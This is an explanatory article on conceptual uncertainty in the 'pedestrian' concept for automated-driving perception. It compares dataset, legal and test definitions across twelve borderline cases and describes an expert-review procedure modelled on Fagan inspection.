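# Conceptual uncertainty in perception specifications: how to find and assess different readings of a concept

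## What conceptual uncertainty in a perception specification is

An automated vehicle depends on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera images, radar returns and similar data into a description of the road around it. Engineers specify in ordinary words that the system must detect pedestrians, cyclists or cars within some distance. "Pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" each name a concept, which is a category the system must recognise, with the attributes it must report, such as position and speed. The concept specification is the written statement of what falls under the concept and which of its states the system must perceive.

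*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as anyone within a road except riders and the occupants of vehicles. Whether this includes a man who crosses the street standing on a kick scooter without a motor depends on what "rider" means, and the definition allows more than one reading. An engineer who takes the word to mean people on bicycles, motorcycles and horses will call him a pedestrian, but a colleague who takes it to mean anyone on wheels will not.

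Each of the two has a reading of the concept, an interpretation that can be seen from the cases it includes and leaves out. The man on the scooter is a borderline case, one that reasonable readings may classify differently. Krzysztof Czarnecki and Rick Salay, who work on vehicle safety at the University of Waterloo in Canada, named this problem conceptual uncertainty in this paper, written for a 2018 workshop on AI safety engineering. They describe it as the room a concept's definition leaves for different interpretations by stakeholders, meaning the developers, labellers, regulators and testers who rely on it. Published definitions also differ over the scooter. *TrafficParticipant*, a vocabulary from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, restricts pedestrians to people who use no mechanical device for their trip, while a guide from the data-labelling company Scale has a class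 called "wheeled pedestrian".

This doubt also arises in working projects. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research institutes. One of them, a senior university researcher, recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant for labelling. A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), adds the question of whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. The two papers list the same participants, so they are one body of evidence. The interviews show that such questions arise, but not how often.

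### How labels become the working definition

Developers usually build the recognition part of such a system with supervised learning, in which they give a model many examples with the right answers and adjust it until its own answers match. In outline, a team building a pedestrian detector first records drives. Labellers, who assign classes or boxes to the recorded data, then mark each person in the frames. They follow a labelling guide, which contains instructions for choosing an object's class. The team trains the model on those labels, then tests it by comparing its output with the labels on recordings the team kept out of training.

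The model never receives the written definition at any of these steps. It learns the concept only from the labels, so they are the working definition, whatever the specification was intended to mean. In a constructed example, the specification is meant to count scooter riders as pedestrians, but the labellers give 900 out of 1,000 of them the class "rider". The trained model will mostly output "rider" for them as well, and a test set from the same labellers will count that output as correct, so the accuracy figure won't reveal the mismatch.

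Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why a set of labelled examples cannot replace a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is finite, may not be representative, and often contains too few dangerous cases because they are rare. Training also cannot serve as verification, because the model is fitted to the training examples and is therefore correct on them by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. The report then assesses the methods in the software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, only about half of the verification and testing methods (50 and 52 per cent) still apply without a specification. These figures rest on the generous assumption that people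 can interpret the inside of the model.

### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay place the definition in a diagram they call the perception triangle, whose corners are the real-world situation, the sensor data and the concept. Two sides represent the steps of perception. The sensory channel leads from the situation to the data, as when light from a person reaches a camera, and the perception algorithm leads from the data to a representation in terms of the concept, such as "pedestrian, standing still". The third side links the concept directly to the world. This mapping gives the concept its meaning by determining which things, in which situations, are instances of it.

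For a single situation, the triangle describes how the system can be wrong about a particular person. Czarnecki's slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give the example of a pedestrian who is standing with a speed of 0, while the algorithm's output leaves both standing at 0 and walking at 0.1 credible. This limited knowledge of the true state is perceptual uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay want developers to estimate it from every source they can identify, as engineers do with measurement uncertainty, because nobody can know the true value needed to claim accuracy. Safety requirements then set bounds on this uncertainty. The bounds vary with the driving situation across the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that the system is designed for.

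The same triangle also applies to all conceivable situations at once, and the concept specification belongs at this level. For pedestrians, it may list pose, extent, dynamic state and activity. The two authors also want it to include features that affect how hard a pedestrian is to perceive, such as clothing, illumination and occlusion (how much of the person another object hides).

Conceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about which things in the world a concept covers. If it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes scooter riders, a man on a scooter has no agreed true class for the algorithm to get right or wrong, and a better camera does not help. Whether a system meets a numerical safety requirement can also depend on how the concept is read. Suppose a detector finds 990 of 1,000 people on foot and 20 of 50 scooter riders. If scooter riders are not pedestrians, the detector misses 1 per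 cent of pedestrians. If they are, it misses 40 of 1,050, or 3.8 per cent, with the same software and the same recordings. The detector therefore meets a requirement of "at most 2 per cent missed" only on the first reading. *Abstraction Engineering* (2024) raises the general problem that if even the specification of what constitutes a hazard is uncertain, it is unclear how anyone can argue successfully that the system is safe.

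### The seven factors, and what the first does to the others

Supervised learning needs two triangles, one for development and one for operation, because vehicles on the road encounter situations that the developers never recorded. In development, the developers have to illustrate the concept with a set of recorded situations that can never be complete. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors, F1 to F7, that influence how well the finished system perceives.

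| Factor | What it covers | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | Stakeholders may interpret the definition differently | F2 and F5 |
| F2 Development situation and scenario coverage | Recordings for training and testing may miss parts of the concept or the operational design domain | F6 |
| F3 Situation or scenario uncertainty | Distance, occlusion, poor light or clutter may hide the state of interest | F5, and perception on the road |
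| F4 Sensor properties | Range, resolution, noise or placement may limit the information the sensors collect | F5, and perception on the road |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | Labellers may disagree or make mistakes | F6, through the training data |
| F6 Model uncertainty | Developers do not fully know what the model has learned or what it will decide | Perception on the road |
| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | Situations or sensors in operation may differ from those in training | Perception on the road |

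Conceptual uncertainty affects both which examples a training dataset covers and how they are labelled. Developers who are unsure whether a scooter rider counts as a "pedestrian" do not know whether to record scooter riders. In a hypothetical case, a team whose narrow reading excludes scooter riders plans its drives around crossings and schools, and records only a dozen of them, by accident. The labellers, who disagree about what the class includes, then label seven of the dozen as pedestrians and five as riders. The model has few examples of scooter riders to learn from, and their labels are inconsistent, so its output for the next one may depend on something incidental, such as a backpack. This can affect how the vehicle drives. Salay and Czarnecki point out that when an object is identified as a pedestrian, planning software can allow for unpredictable movement and choose a more cautious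 path.

Conceptual uncertainty gets worse when the people who apply a definition are far removed from the people who wrote it. Participants told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers' requirements had reached labellers incomplete or altered, that one labelling guide was 140 pages long, and that some labellers said they would do better work if they knew what the data was for. One participant said that the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", and that interpretations differed. In the participants' professional judgement, vague guidance also lowers model accuracy. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models on competing sets of labels.

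Czarnecki and Salay name two methods for assessing the first factor. The first is qualitative, such as having experts review the definition. The second is quantitative and uses statistics on labelling disagreement, together with additional feedback from the labellers. This takes more effort than ordinary labelling, because the labellers must also record features of the concept and the scene that bear on F2 and F3. The paper is a position paper that covers all this in two sentences and reports no measurements from either method. It lists what to look at but gives no procedure for the assessment and no threshold for how much disagreement is too much. It leaves the systematic analysis of how to measure the factors as a next step.

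### Why nobody can simply complete the definition

The obvious remedy is to keep adding sentences until no borderline case remains. Salay and Czarnecki show where this runs out. Let F be a classifier that answers yes or no to the question whether an image I shows a pedestrian. Two kinds of condition can constrain it:

- A sufficient condition guarantees a yes: if I satisfies the condition, then F(I) = yes.
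- A necessary condition holds for every yes: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies the condition.

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet. A complete definition would have to be both sufficient and necessary, but many objects meet the necessary condition and fail the sufficient one. Some of these, such as a person who is in a wheelchair, has one arm or has their head hidden behind something, still count as pedestrians for the researchers. Others, such as a litter bin, do not. Both conditions are qualified by "with high likelihood", and the man on the scooter shows why. He has all the limbs and is standing, so he satisfies the sufficient condition, but the definition that the same two researchers give in their position paper excludes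 riders.

Besides these exceptions, there is what they call the grounding problem. In first-order logic, the sufficient condition requires parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h in the image such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′) and Head(h) all hold, with two different legs, two different arms and the right connections. The formula is exact, but to apply it to a grid of pixels, someone has to specify which pixels make up a leg, and "leg" and "torso" are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Defining "leg" in terms of "thigh" and "shin" would only raise the same problem for those words. Salay and Czarnecki see a partial solution in descriptions closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame model of the body, but developers still have to train such a model partly from examples.

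Other safety researchers reach a similar conclusion about specifications in general. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a complete specification of the correct output for every input is infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. Gansch and Adee make the same claim about complex autonomous systems in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed a quality expert who had found in practice that the harder one tries to define edge cases, the more exceptions appear.

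A team can still settle particular borderline cases. The grounding problem is an obstacle to a definition that software could check against pixels, but the people who read a labelling guide already know what a leg is. The sentence "a person standing on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian" settles one dispute among them without having to define a leg. Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can. A team can therefore reduce conceptual uncertainty case by case, though it should not expect to complete the definition.

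### Unclear definitions, poor views and mistakes

Labellers can disagree about an object even when they agree about the concept. Czarnecki and Salay attribute labelling uncertainty to limited knowledge of the concept, too little information from the scene or sensors, and accidental mistakes. The following examples are invented.

Suppose a man on a kick scooter crosses ten metres ahead of the camera in full daylight. Two labellers both see the man, the scooter and his foot on the deck, but one labels him "pedestrian" and the other "rider". Their disagreement is an example of conceptual uncertainty, because a sharper image would change neither label.

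At dusk, a dark upright shape stands 80 metres away, half behind a parked van. Two labellers agree that a standing person is a pedestrian, but one sees a person and the other sees a post. This is visual ambiguity, which is doubt about what an object is because the recording shows too little of it. It can occur even when the definition is clear. A later frame, taken closer to the van, may show whether the shape is a person or a post.

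A picture clearly shows a woman walking across the road. The definition is also clear, but one labeller, near the end of a long shift, clicks "rider" by accident and corrects the label as soon as a colleague points to it.

These causes are not always distinguishable in a recording. If the van hides the lower half of the man on the scooter, two labellers may choose different classes because they hold different readings or because only one of them noticed the handlebar, and the stored labels would be the same in both cases.

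## How developers, labellers, regulators and testers define a pedestrian

An assessment of conceptual uncertainty starts with the readings already in use. The team collects every document that defines the concept and applies each definition to the same borderline cases. The resulting table shows where the definitions agree, conflict or leave a case undecided. This takes no labellers or software, so a team can do it before recording any data.

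The documents that define "pedestrian" come from four groups. Developers have a requirements specification, which may borrow its wording from a dictionary or a standard. Labellers work from a labelling guide, and the publishers of public datasets describe their classes in papers and on websites. Regulators write traffic codes and vehicle standards. For a car sold in Europe, these include the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the national traffic code and UN Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking. For a car sold in the United States, they include the state vehicle codes and FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking. Testers have protocols, such as those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers.

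Rules on automated driving also belong on the list, especially where they use the wider term "vulnerable road user", which may cover people whom "pedestrian" leaves out. Governments and test bodies amend their texts, so the team should note each document's version and date, and the exact words that determine each case.

The comparison below uses twelve cases:

- Five of them involve wheels: a person pushing a bicycle, a person seated on a stopped bicycle with one foot on the ground, a person standing on a moving kick scooter, a person using a wheelchair, and a child in a pushchair.
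- Four concern what a person is doing: a road worker on foot, a person lying in the road, a person sitting on a kerb, and a person getting out of a car.
- The remaining three only look like people: a person pictured on a poster, a mannequin, and a reflection in a window.

The descriptions should stick to what a camera could show. "A person riding a kick scooter" would already contain the disputed word.

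### An engineer's attempt with a dictionary

A working group in Toulouse, with members from aviation, rail and car companies including Airbus, SNCF and Renault, studies how to certify systems that contain machine learning. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the group starts from the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs, so the group replaces "pedestrian" with "person" to match what the specification is meant to achieve. But "person" is very ambiguous, and the dictionary's explanation, "human", helps little. Each term leads to another without end, as "leg" led to "thigh" and "shin" for Salay and Czarnecki.

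The replacement also covers drivers, passengers and cyclists, whom nobody meant to include, so the engineer now has to exclude them. The resulting definition would be close to Czarnecki and Salay's, where the difficulty is in defining "rider" and "occupant" instead.

In a footnote, Delseny and colleagues add that the dictionary definition may be invalid, not just ambiguous. "A person going on foot" clearly excludes a wheelchair user, so everyone who applies it will reach the same answer, but that answer is wrong for a vehicle that has to avoid hitting people. An assessor who compares documents can therefore find definitions that are clear but unsuitable, as well as ones that are unclear.

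When a written specification can't fully describe what a system should do, the training data can complete it, and for some functions the data may be the only way to specify the behaviour. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as part of the specification and want it to meet the same requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. On this view, a team has to collect the class definitions of every dataset it trains on along with its requirements document, even if another organisation wrote those definitions years earlier for a different purpose.

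### What the datasets tell their labellers

CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, classifies people by posture. The images come from an older dataset, Cityscapes, which divides people into "person" and "rider". *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) divides them further into four classes: pedestrians, who walk, run or stand; riders, who ride bicycles or motorbikes; sitting persons; and other persons, who have unusual postures such as stretching. Of about 35,000 people, 83 per cent are pedestrians, 10 per cent are riders and 5 per cent are sitting.

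Posture also determines how a labeller draws the box. For pedestrians and riders, the labeller draws a line from the top of the head to the middle of the feet, and software turns it into a box of fixed proportions. That method doesn't suit someone who is sitting, so people labelled as "sitting" or "other" get a box around their visible parts only. This division is convenient for training a detector, but it doesn't show whom a car should brake for. The labellers also searched each image for posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and marked them as ignore regions, which the scoring skips.

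*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) labels more than 238,000 people in images from 31 European cities as pedestrians or riders. It also records whether each rider is using a bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair. Wheelchair users and children in buggies therefore count as riders. "Scooter" is ambiguous because it can mean a kick scooter or a motor scooter with a seat. The dataset includes people who are sitting or lying down and tags their posture. Posters and reflections have a separate class.

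KITTI, which dates from 2012, was the first large driving dataset to combine several kinds of sensor. Its classes, as listed in Voxel51's labelling tutorial *Step 4*, include "Pedestrian", "Person_sitting", "Cyclist" and a catch-all, "Misc". The names make it clear how to label a person on a kerb, but not whether a wheelchair user crossing the road counts as sitting, or which class a person on a scooter belongs to.

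In nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the labellers used one set of classes and the official benchmarks use another. There are 23 classes in the labels. For the detection benchmark, *nuScenes* (2020) merges them into ten:

- Adults, children, construction workers and police officers become "pedestrian".
- Wheelchair users, people in pushchairs and users of "personal mobility" devices become "void", which means that the benchmark does not include them.

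*nuScenes* (2020) gives a practical reason for its selection of classes. The researchers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labelled boxes. The box counts alone can't explain the outcome, which also depended on a decision about what counts as a pedestrian. The dataset has 9,161 boxes for construction workers, 2,066 for children and 727 for police officers. All three groups fall below the limit, but they stayed in the pedestrian class because somebody judged them similar enough to adults. The 503 boxes for wheelchair users were left out, although the full name of their class, like those of the other two void groups, begins with "human.pedestrian".

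The decision hardly affects the results. The three void groups contain 1,970 boxes in total, or 0.9 per cent of all the boxes for people in these seven classes. If the benchmark counted them, in the same proportions, a detector that missed them all would lose less than one percentage point of its overall detection rate.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes a dataset with different class lists for different tasks. For boxes in camera images, Waymo lists vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and refers users to a separate specification for the details. For labelling each point or pixel, it lists pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists, with separate classes for bicycles and motorcycles. The first list does not make clear which class a motorcyclist belongs to, and neither list settles how to classify scooters. Comparing datasets by class names alone misses most of the rules that matter.

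Even the full guide may not show how labellers settled a difficult case. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, report that Scale labelled nuScenes with several rounds of quality assurance that remain undocumented, and that outside labelling companies usually keep such procedures private. The nuScenes team also made its own checks, including one on the class of every tracked object. A team that buys labels should therefore ask the supplier for its record of labellers' questions and the answers to them, because those answers are also part of the definition.

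### The twelve cases side by side

The table applies six definitions to the cases. "Included" means the definition counts the case as a pedestrian, "excluded" means it puts the case in another class or rules it out, and "silent" means its wording does not settle the case. The KITTI and nuScenes columns are based on class names and recorded attributes, and the longer instructions given to labellers may settle more cases.

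| Case | Czarnecki and Salay | Merriam-Webster | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | KITTI | nuScenes benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | included | included | included | included | silent | silent |
| Seated on a stopped bicycle, one foot down | silent | excluded | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Standing on a moving kick scooter | silent | excluded | silent | excluded | silent | excluded |
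| Using a wheelchair | silent | excluded | excluded | excluded | silent | excluded |
| Child in a pushchair | silent | excluded | excluded | excluded | silent | excluded |
| Road worker on foot | included | included | included | included | silent | included |
| Lying in the road | included | excluded | excluded | included | silent | included |
| Sitting on a kerb | silent | excluded | excluded | included | excluded | included |
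| Getting out of a car | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Pictured on a poster | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | silent | silent |
| Mannequin | excluded | excluded | excluded | silent | silent | silent |
| Reflection in a window | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | silent | silent |

Several entries are inferences from the wording. Zhang and colleagues do not mention wheelchairs, for example, but they give sitting people their own class, and a wheelchair user sits. A person on a kick scooter is harder to classify under their scheme, because he stands like a pedestrian but rides something that is neither a bicycle nor a motorbike. The nuScenes entries for people who sit or lie down are based on the dataset's treatment of posture as an attribute that does not change a person's class. Another person might dispute a few of these entries, and the team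 should mark any disputed entry as "silent" until someone settles it.

### What a conflict shows, and what a silence shows

The rows for a person lying in the road and a person sitting on a kerb each contain directly opposite decisions. If a team trains one detector on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons together, a woman sitting on a kerb is a "sitting person" in some images and a "pedestrian" in others, even though every labeller followed their instructions. Unless the team first converts the labels to one scheme, the detector learns from contradictory examples.

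Where a document is silent, whoever applies it has to decide. The clearest example is a person getting out of a car, because none of the six definitions specifies when an occupant becomes a pedestrian. In a hypothetical case, a driver takes three seconds to get out, and the dataset has two labelled frames per second. One labeller starts marking him as a pedestrian in the second frame, when his foot touches the road, and another in the fifth, when he stands clear of the door. They disagree about three of the six frames, and an approaching car may have to brake for him during that time.

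The label format can influence such cases too. According to Fong and colleagues, the class of a tracked object in nuScenes does not change over time. Under such a rule, when a cyclist stops, puts a foot down and then gets off to push, the labeller can either keep the old class throughout or end one track and begin another. The labelling guide would have to say which to do, and at what moment.

A labelling study can measure the disagreement that a silence tends to produce among labellers, but a conflict between two documents may produce no disagreement. If every labeller applies the EuroCity Persons rule, all of them will call a wheelchair user a rider, and their labels will match perfectly even though the regulator or the customer may reject that reading. A team can find such a conflict only by comparing the documents or asking the people responsible for them.

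All four definitions that settle the wheelchair case exclude it, but with different consequences. In EuroCity Persons, the wheelchair user still has a box and a class, so a detector can learn to find her as a rider. In the nuScenes benchmark, a detector gets no credit for finding her. The dictionary definition would leave her out of the specification altogether. Because definitions can agree on an exclusion and still differ in this way, the team should note beside every "excluded" entry whether the system must still detect the case under another name.

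Posters need a similar note. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons both exclude them from the pedestrian class, but CityPersons does not penalise a detector for reporting a person on a poster, because the poster lies in an ignore region. Braun and colleagues count the same report as a false detection, with the needs of the application in mind, and found that depictions and reflections were among the main sources of such errors. A developer who looks only at the CityPersons score might never learn that the car brakes for people on posters.

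Differences of this kind are common in public data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) surveys 78 datasets of traffic scenes and lists inconsistent or insufficient labelling among the recurring limitations. Borrowing a definition from a well-known dataset won't avoid the problem. *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases* (2024), a guide from the labelling company Segments.ai, gives several public guidelines as examples but notes that copying one is often not straightforward.

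### Definitions in law and public records

Traffic codes define pedestrians in order to assign rights and duties, such as who may use a pavement and who must give way. Section 467 of California's Vehicle Code, for example, has for years counted as a pedestrian anyone who is on foot or uses a human-powered means of transport other than a bicycle. It also includes people who need a powered wheelchair because of a disability. Under this wording, the man on the kick scooter and the wheelchair user are both pedestrians. Both classifications contradict EuroCity Persons and the nuScenes benchmark. A table that compares only datasets would not show these conflicts, so a team should add a column for the traffic code of each place where the vehicle will drive.

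The first part of California's definition does not cover someone riding an electric scooter, because the scooter isn't human-powered. But NEMSIS, the US national information system for emergency medical services, uses the injury code "Pedestrian on standing electric scooter". After a collision in California, the rider may therefore be a pedestrian in the ambulance record but not under the traffic code.

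Each definition can be reasonable for its own purpose, but combining them in a safety argument can mislead. Suppose a developer claims that its vehicles injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. If the figure for human drivers comes from medical records that count scooter riders as pedestrians, and the developer's figure leaves them out, the comparison favours the developer even if its vehicles are no safer. The document collection should therefore include the definitions behind any accident statistics used in the safety case.

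The legal class also gives little information about how a person moves, which the vehicle needs. From a distance, someone on an electric scooter can look like a pedestrian while travelling at the speed of a cyclist. In the *nuScenes* data, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. At those speeds, a pedestrian covers 2.6 metres in two seconds and a bicycle covers 8. A team that includes scooter riders under "pedestrian" should state in the concept specification that pedestrians can reach cycling speeds. Otherwise the planning software may treat everyone in the class as walking.

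### How a test can become the definition

A test has to turn a word into particular objects to count or put on a track, and benchmarks show how much this can narrow the word's meaning. For the standard CityPersons score, Zhang and colleagues count only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall in the image and at most 35 per cent hidden. Riders, sitting persons and other persons do not affect the score. "Pedestrian" in the reported miss rate therefore means someone who walks, runs or stands, is fairly close and is mostly visible. The restriction is openly stated and has good technical reasons, but someone copying the miss rate into a safety document can easily leave it out.

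EuroCity Persons narrows the concept at the same stage. Its labellers mark people who sit or lie as pedestrians, but Braun and colleagues treat these people as ignore regions when scoring a detector, so a detector could miss all of them without affecting its score. The table's "included" entry for a person lying in the road is therefore correct for the labels but misleading for the test. Where a dataset's labelling guide and scoring rules differ like this, the team should give them separate columns.

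Whole-vehicle tests narrow the concept further because they can't safely put real people in front of a car that might fail to stop. FMVSS 127, UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP's protocols instead use dummies that represent an adult or a child on foot. These tests fix details such as the dummy's path and speed and the car's speed, so that different laboratories get comparable results. This precision is necessary for a fair test, but it also limits the test to a small part of the concept.

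One hypothetical braking system detects people only when they are upright and on foot. Another also detects wheelchair users, people lying in the road and people on scooters. Both stop for the test dummy in every run, so both pass, and the result doesn't show which reading of "pedestrian" the developer chose. The second system costs more to develop because its developer has to record and label rare cases, and it may brake unnecessarily more often. If the test is the only requirement that affects sales or approval, developers have a reason to build the first system, even if the written definition remains as broad as before.

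A test dummy is also a mannequin, which is one of the twelve cases. Three of the six definitions exclude mannequins, and Zhang and colleagues had labellers mark them so that detectors would not be trained on them as examples of people. But a car on the test track must brake for a dummy, so a perception system that reliably distinguished mannequins from living people and ignored the mannequins would fail the test. A developer whose specification excludes mannequins therefore has to add an exception for test dummies or accept that the system will sometimes brake for a mannequin outside a clothes shop.

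## Reviewing a definition with experts

Comparing documents leaves some cases undecided, and it can't show how the people who use the documents fill those gaps. Expert review means asking them. Czarnecki and Salay suggest this but give no procedure. Software engineers have an older method for finding faults in written documents, the Fagan inspection, published in an IBM journal in 1976. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied it to the specification of a braking system that detects pedestrians.

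In their version, a document's authors explain its structure to the reviewers, and each reviewer then reads it alone and notes questions and faults. Everyone meets to compare notes. The authors revise the document, and the reviewers who found the faults check that the revision fixes them.

To assess a concept, the reviewers also have to apply the definition to particular cases, such as the twelve in the comparison table. Someone who reads "except riders" may see nothing wrong with it until she has to decide about the man on the kick scooter. The whole procedure then has six steps:

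1. Choose reviewers from every group that relies on the definition.
2. Have each of them judge all the cases alone and in writing.
3. Compare the forms and pick out the cases that need discussion.
4. Discuss those cases in a meeting.
5. Log every case that stays unresolved, with the competing readings.
6. Revise the definition and have the reviewers apply the new wording to all the cases again.

### Choosing the reviewers

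The panel needs people from development, labelling, regulation and testing. The developers should include someone who works on the planning software as well as someone who writes perception requirements, because the planning software has to act on the class. The labelling staff should include someone who labels every day, not only a manager. The experts whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recommended similar mixed teams, with domain experts, data scientists, lawyers and labelling coordinators. One said that tool developers, labellers and product owners meet before finalising the requirements.

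A regulator may not want to join a manufacturer's panel. A type-approval specialist, who prepares a vehicle's application for approval, can take the regulator's place, but their interpretation of the rules should then be recorded as a specialist's, not the regulator's.

Two reviewers from each group are better than one, because a single reviewer may hold a view that colleagues don't share. With eight reviewers and twelve cases, the team collects 96 forms, which takes each reviewer an hour if a form takes five minutes. The person who wrote the definition can organise the review but shouldn't fill in forms, since she knows what she meant and may read that meaning into the text.

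### What each reviewer writes down

| Field | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Included, excluded or "cannot tell" |
| Clause | The exact words that decide the case, or "none" |
| Reason | How those words lead to the verdict |
| Expected behaviour | What the vehicle should do, and how it should expect the person to move |
| Reversal | The smallest change to the case that would reverse the verdict |

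Without a "cannot tell" option, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses look like readings. The answer "none" in the second field is also informative. If all eight reviewers include the road worker but none can cite a clause, they agree out of habit, which a new labeller in another country may not share.

The expected behaviour needs its own field because a verdict can have consequences that the reviewer doesn't intend. SMIRK, the system that Borg and colleagues built, must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so the definition of "pedestrian" determines both when the car must brake and when it must not. The project identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something else, which the researchers call ghost braking. Under this requirement, a reviewer who excludes the man on the scooter has ruled that SMIRK should not brake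 for him. Her answer in the fourth field shows whether she assumes that another system in the car will do it, as Borg and colleagues assume for large animals, or hasn't thought about it.

### Why reviewers judge alone before they talk

The SMIRK reviewers had two weeks to read alone before they met. Borg and colleagues did not test whether this works better than another order, but there are good reasons to read first. If the first speaker in a meeting says that the man on the scooter is obviously a pedestrian, people who hadn't considered the case may accept this without checking the text. Once all eight agree, nobody can tell whether the definition was clear or one person persuaded the other seven. The difference matters because the labellers who use the definition later will have only the text.

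Separate judgements also make it possible to estimate how much the review has missed. Borg and colleagues used the reviewers' independent findings for this purpose, with a technique called capture-recapture that biologists use to count wild animals. In its simplest form, with two reviewers, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. In a constructed example, two reviewers each list borderline cases that the team's own list lacks. One finds 8, the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimate is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 cases. Together the reviewers have found 10 different ones, so about two are still missing.

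If the two had instead talked first and each handed in the same 10 cases, the formula would give 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, and the team would conclude that nothing was missing. Even with independent lists, the estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes every case is equally easy to think of. Both reviewers are likely to think of the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

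### A worked form for the kick-scooter rider

In this constructed example, two reviewers apply Czarnecki and Salay's definition to a man standing on a moving kick scooter without a motor. The definition excludes riders and vehicle occupants.

| Field | Perception developer | Type-approval specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Included | Included |
| Clause | "Riders" | "Riders" |
| Reason | A rider sits on something, and this man is standing | A rider uses a bicycle or a motor, and this man uses neither |
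| Expected behaviour | Brake if he is in the way; expect walking speed | Brake if he is in the way; expect the speed of a cyclist |
| Reversal | He sits down | The scooter has a motor |

The two reviewers disagree about what the word means, although they both cite it and reach the same verdict on this case. A count of verdicts would therefore record the case as settled. The developer would include a woman standing on an electric scooter, while the specialist would exclude her. They would also disagree about a man who pushes the wheels of his own wheelchair. The developer would exclude him because he is sitting, and the specialist would include him because he has neither a bicycle nor a motor.

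The electric scooter, which isn't one of the twelve cases, comes up only because the specialist wrote down what would reverse the verdict. Whoever compares the forms should therefore look for pairs with the same verdict but different reasons, and write a new case on which those reasons lead to different answers. Both reviewers then judge the new case on their own, as before.

The reviewers also differ in the fourth field. Both want the car to brake for the man, but the planning software would predict very different positions for him at walking speed and at cycling speed. Conversely, reviewers can disagree about the verdict but agree about everything the vehicle should do. Their dispute may then be only about the name of the class, but it still matters to labellers, who have to choose one.

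### Discussing the cases and logging the rest

Before the meeting, the organiser gives everyone the completed forms with the reviewers' names removed. The group starts with cases where the expected behaviours conflict, since a mistake there could injure someone, and leaves disputes about terminology until later. The group hears every reading of a case before anyone tries to settle it. Reviewers may change their minds, but their original answers stay in the record unaltered. The organiser notes each change beside the original answer, with the argument that prompted it.

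It helps to agree on terms first. Borg and colleagues spent a lot of time explaining "false positive" within their project, because newcomers couldn't see how a detected pedestrian could count as one. The scoring rule compares the detector's box with the correct box, so a detection with a badly placed box counts as false. The team eventually used "false positive" only for the detector and "ghost braking" for the car. A panel that hasn't made such a distinction may argue about whether a pedestrian was detected when its members disagree about whether the box was placed well enough.

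The group shouldn't vote on cases that remain open. A five-to-three vote produces a verdict, but three of the eight people who know the definition best still read it differently, and so will some of its users. The log should instead give:

- the case and the competing readings, in the reviewers' own words
- the groups that hold each reading
- what the vehicle would do under each reading
- the person who has the authority to decide, and a date for the decision.

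A written log matters because people forget spoken decisions. One machine-learning expert at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that teams which label their own data may pass on details in meetings instead of documenting them, and that people easily forget them. Another participant said that a supervisor may change a label because of a different interpretation. If nobody records the reason, the change looks like a corrected mistake, which hides the disagreement about the concept. The log also becomes evidence for the safety case.

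When the authors revise the text, they should link each change to the case that prompted it. In the SMIRK project, every change could be traced to an entry in the version history. The reviewers then have to judge all the cases again, because a sentence added to settle one case can change how the definition applies to another. If the authors add "a person who stands on a device is a pedestrian" to settle the kick scooter case, they also include a man who stands on the pedals of his bicycle.

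### What the SMIRK inspection changed

SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its radar detects an object on a collision course, and a model trained on camera images decides whether the object is a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues limited its operational design domain to rural roads, clear daylight and at most one pedestrian at a time. They held one formal inspection of the system requirements and another of the data specification. The reviewers came from the organisations behind the paper, and all worked in automotive research and development.

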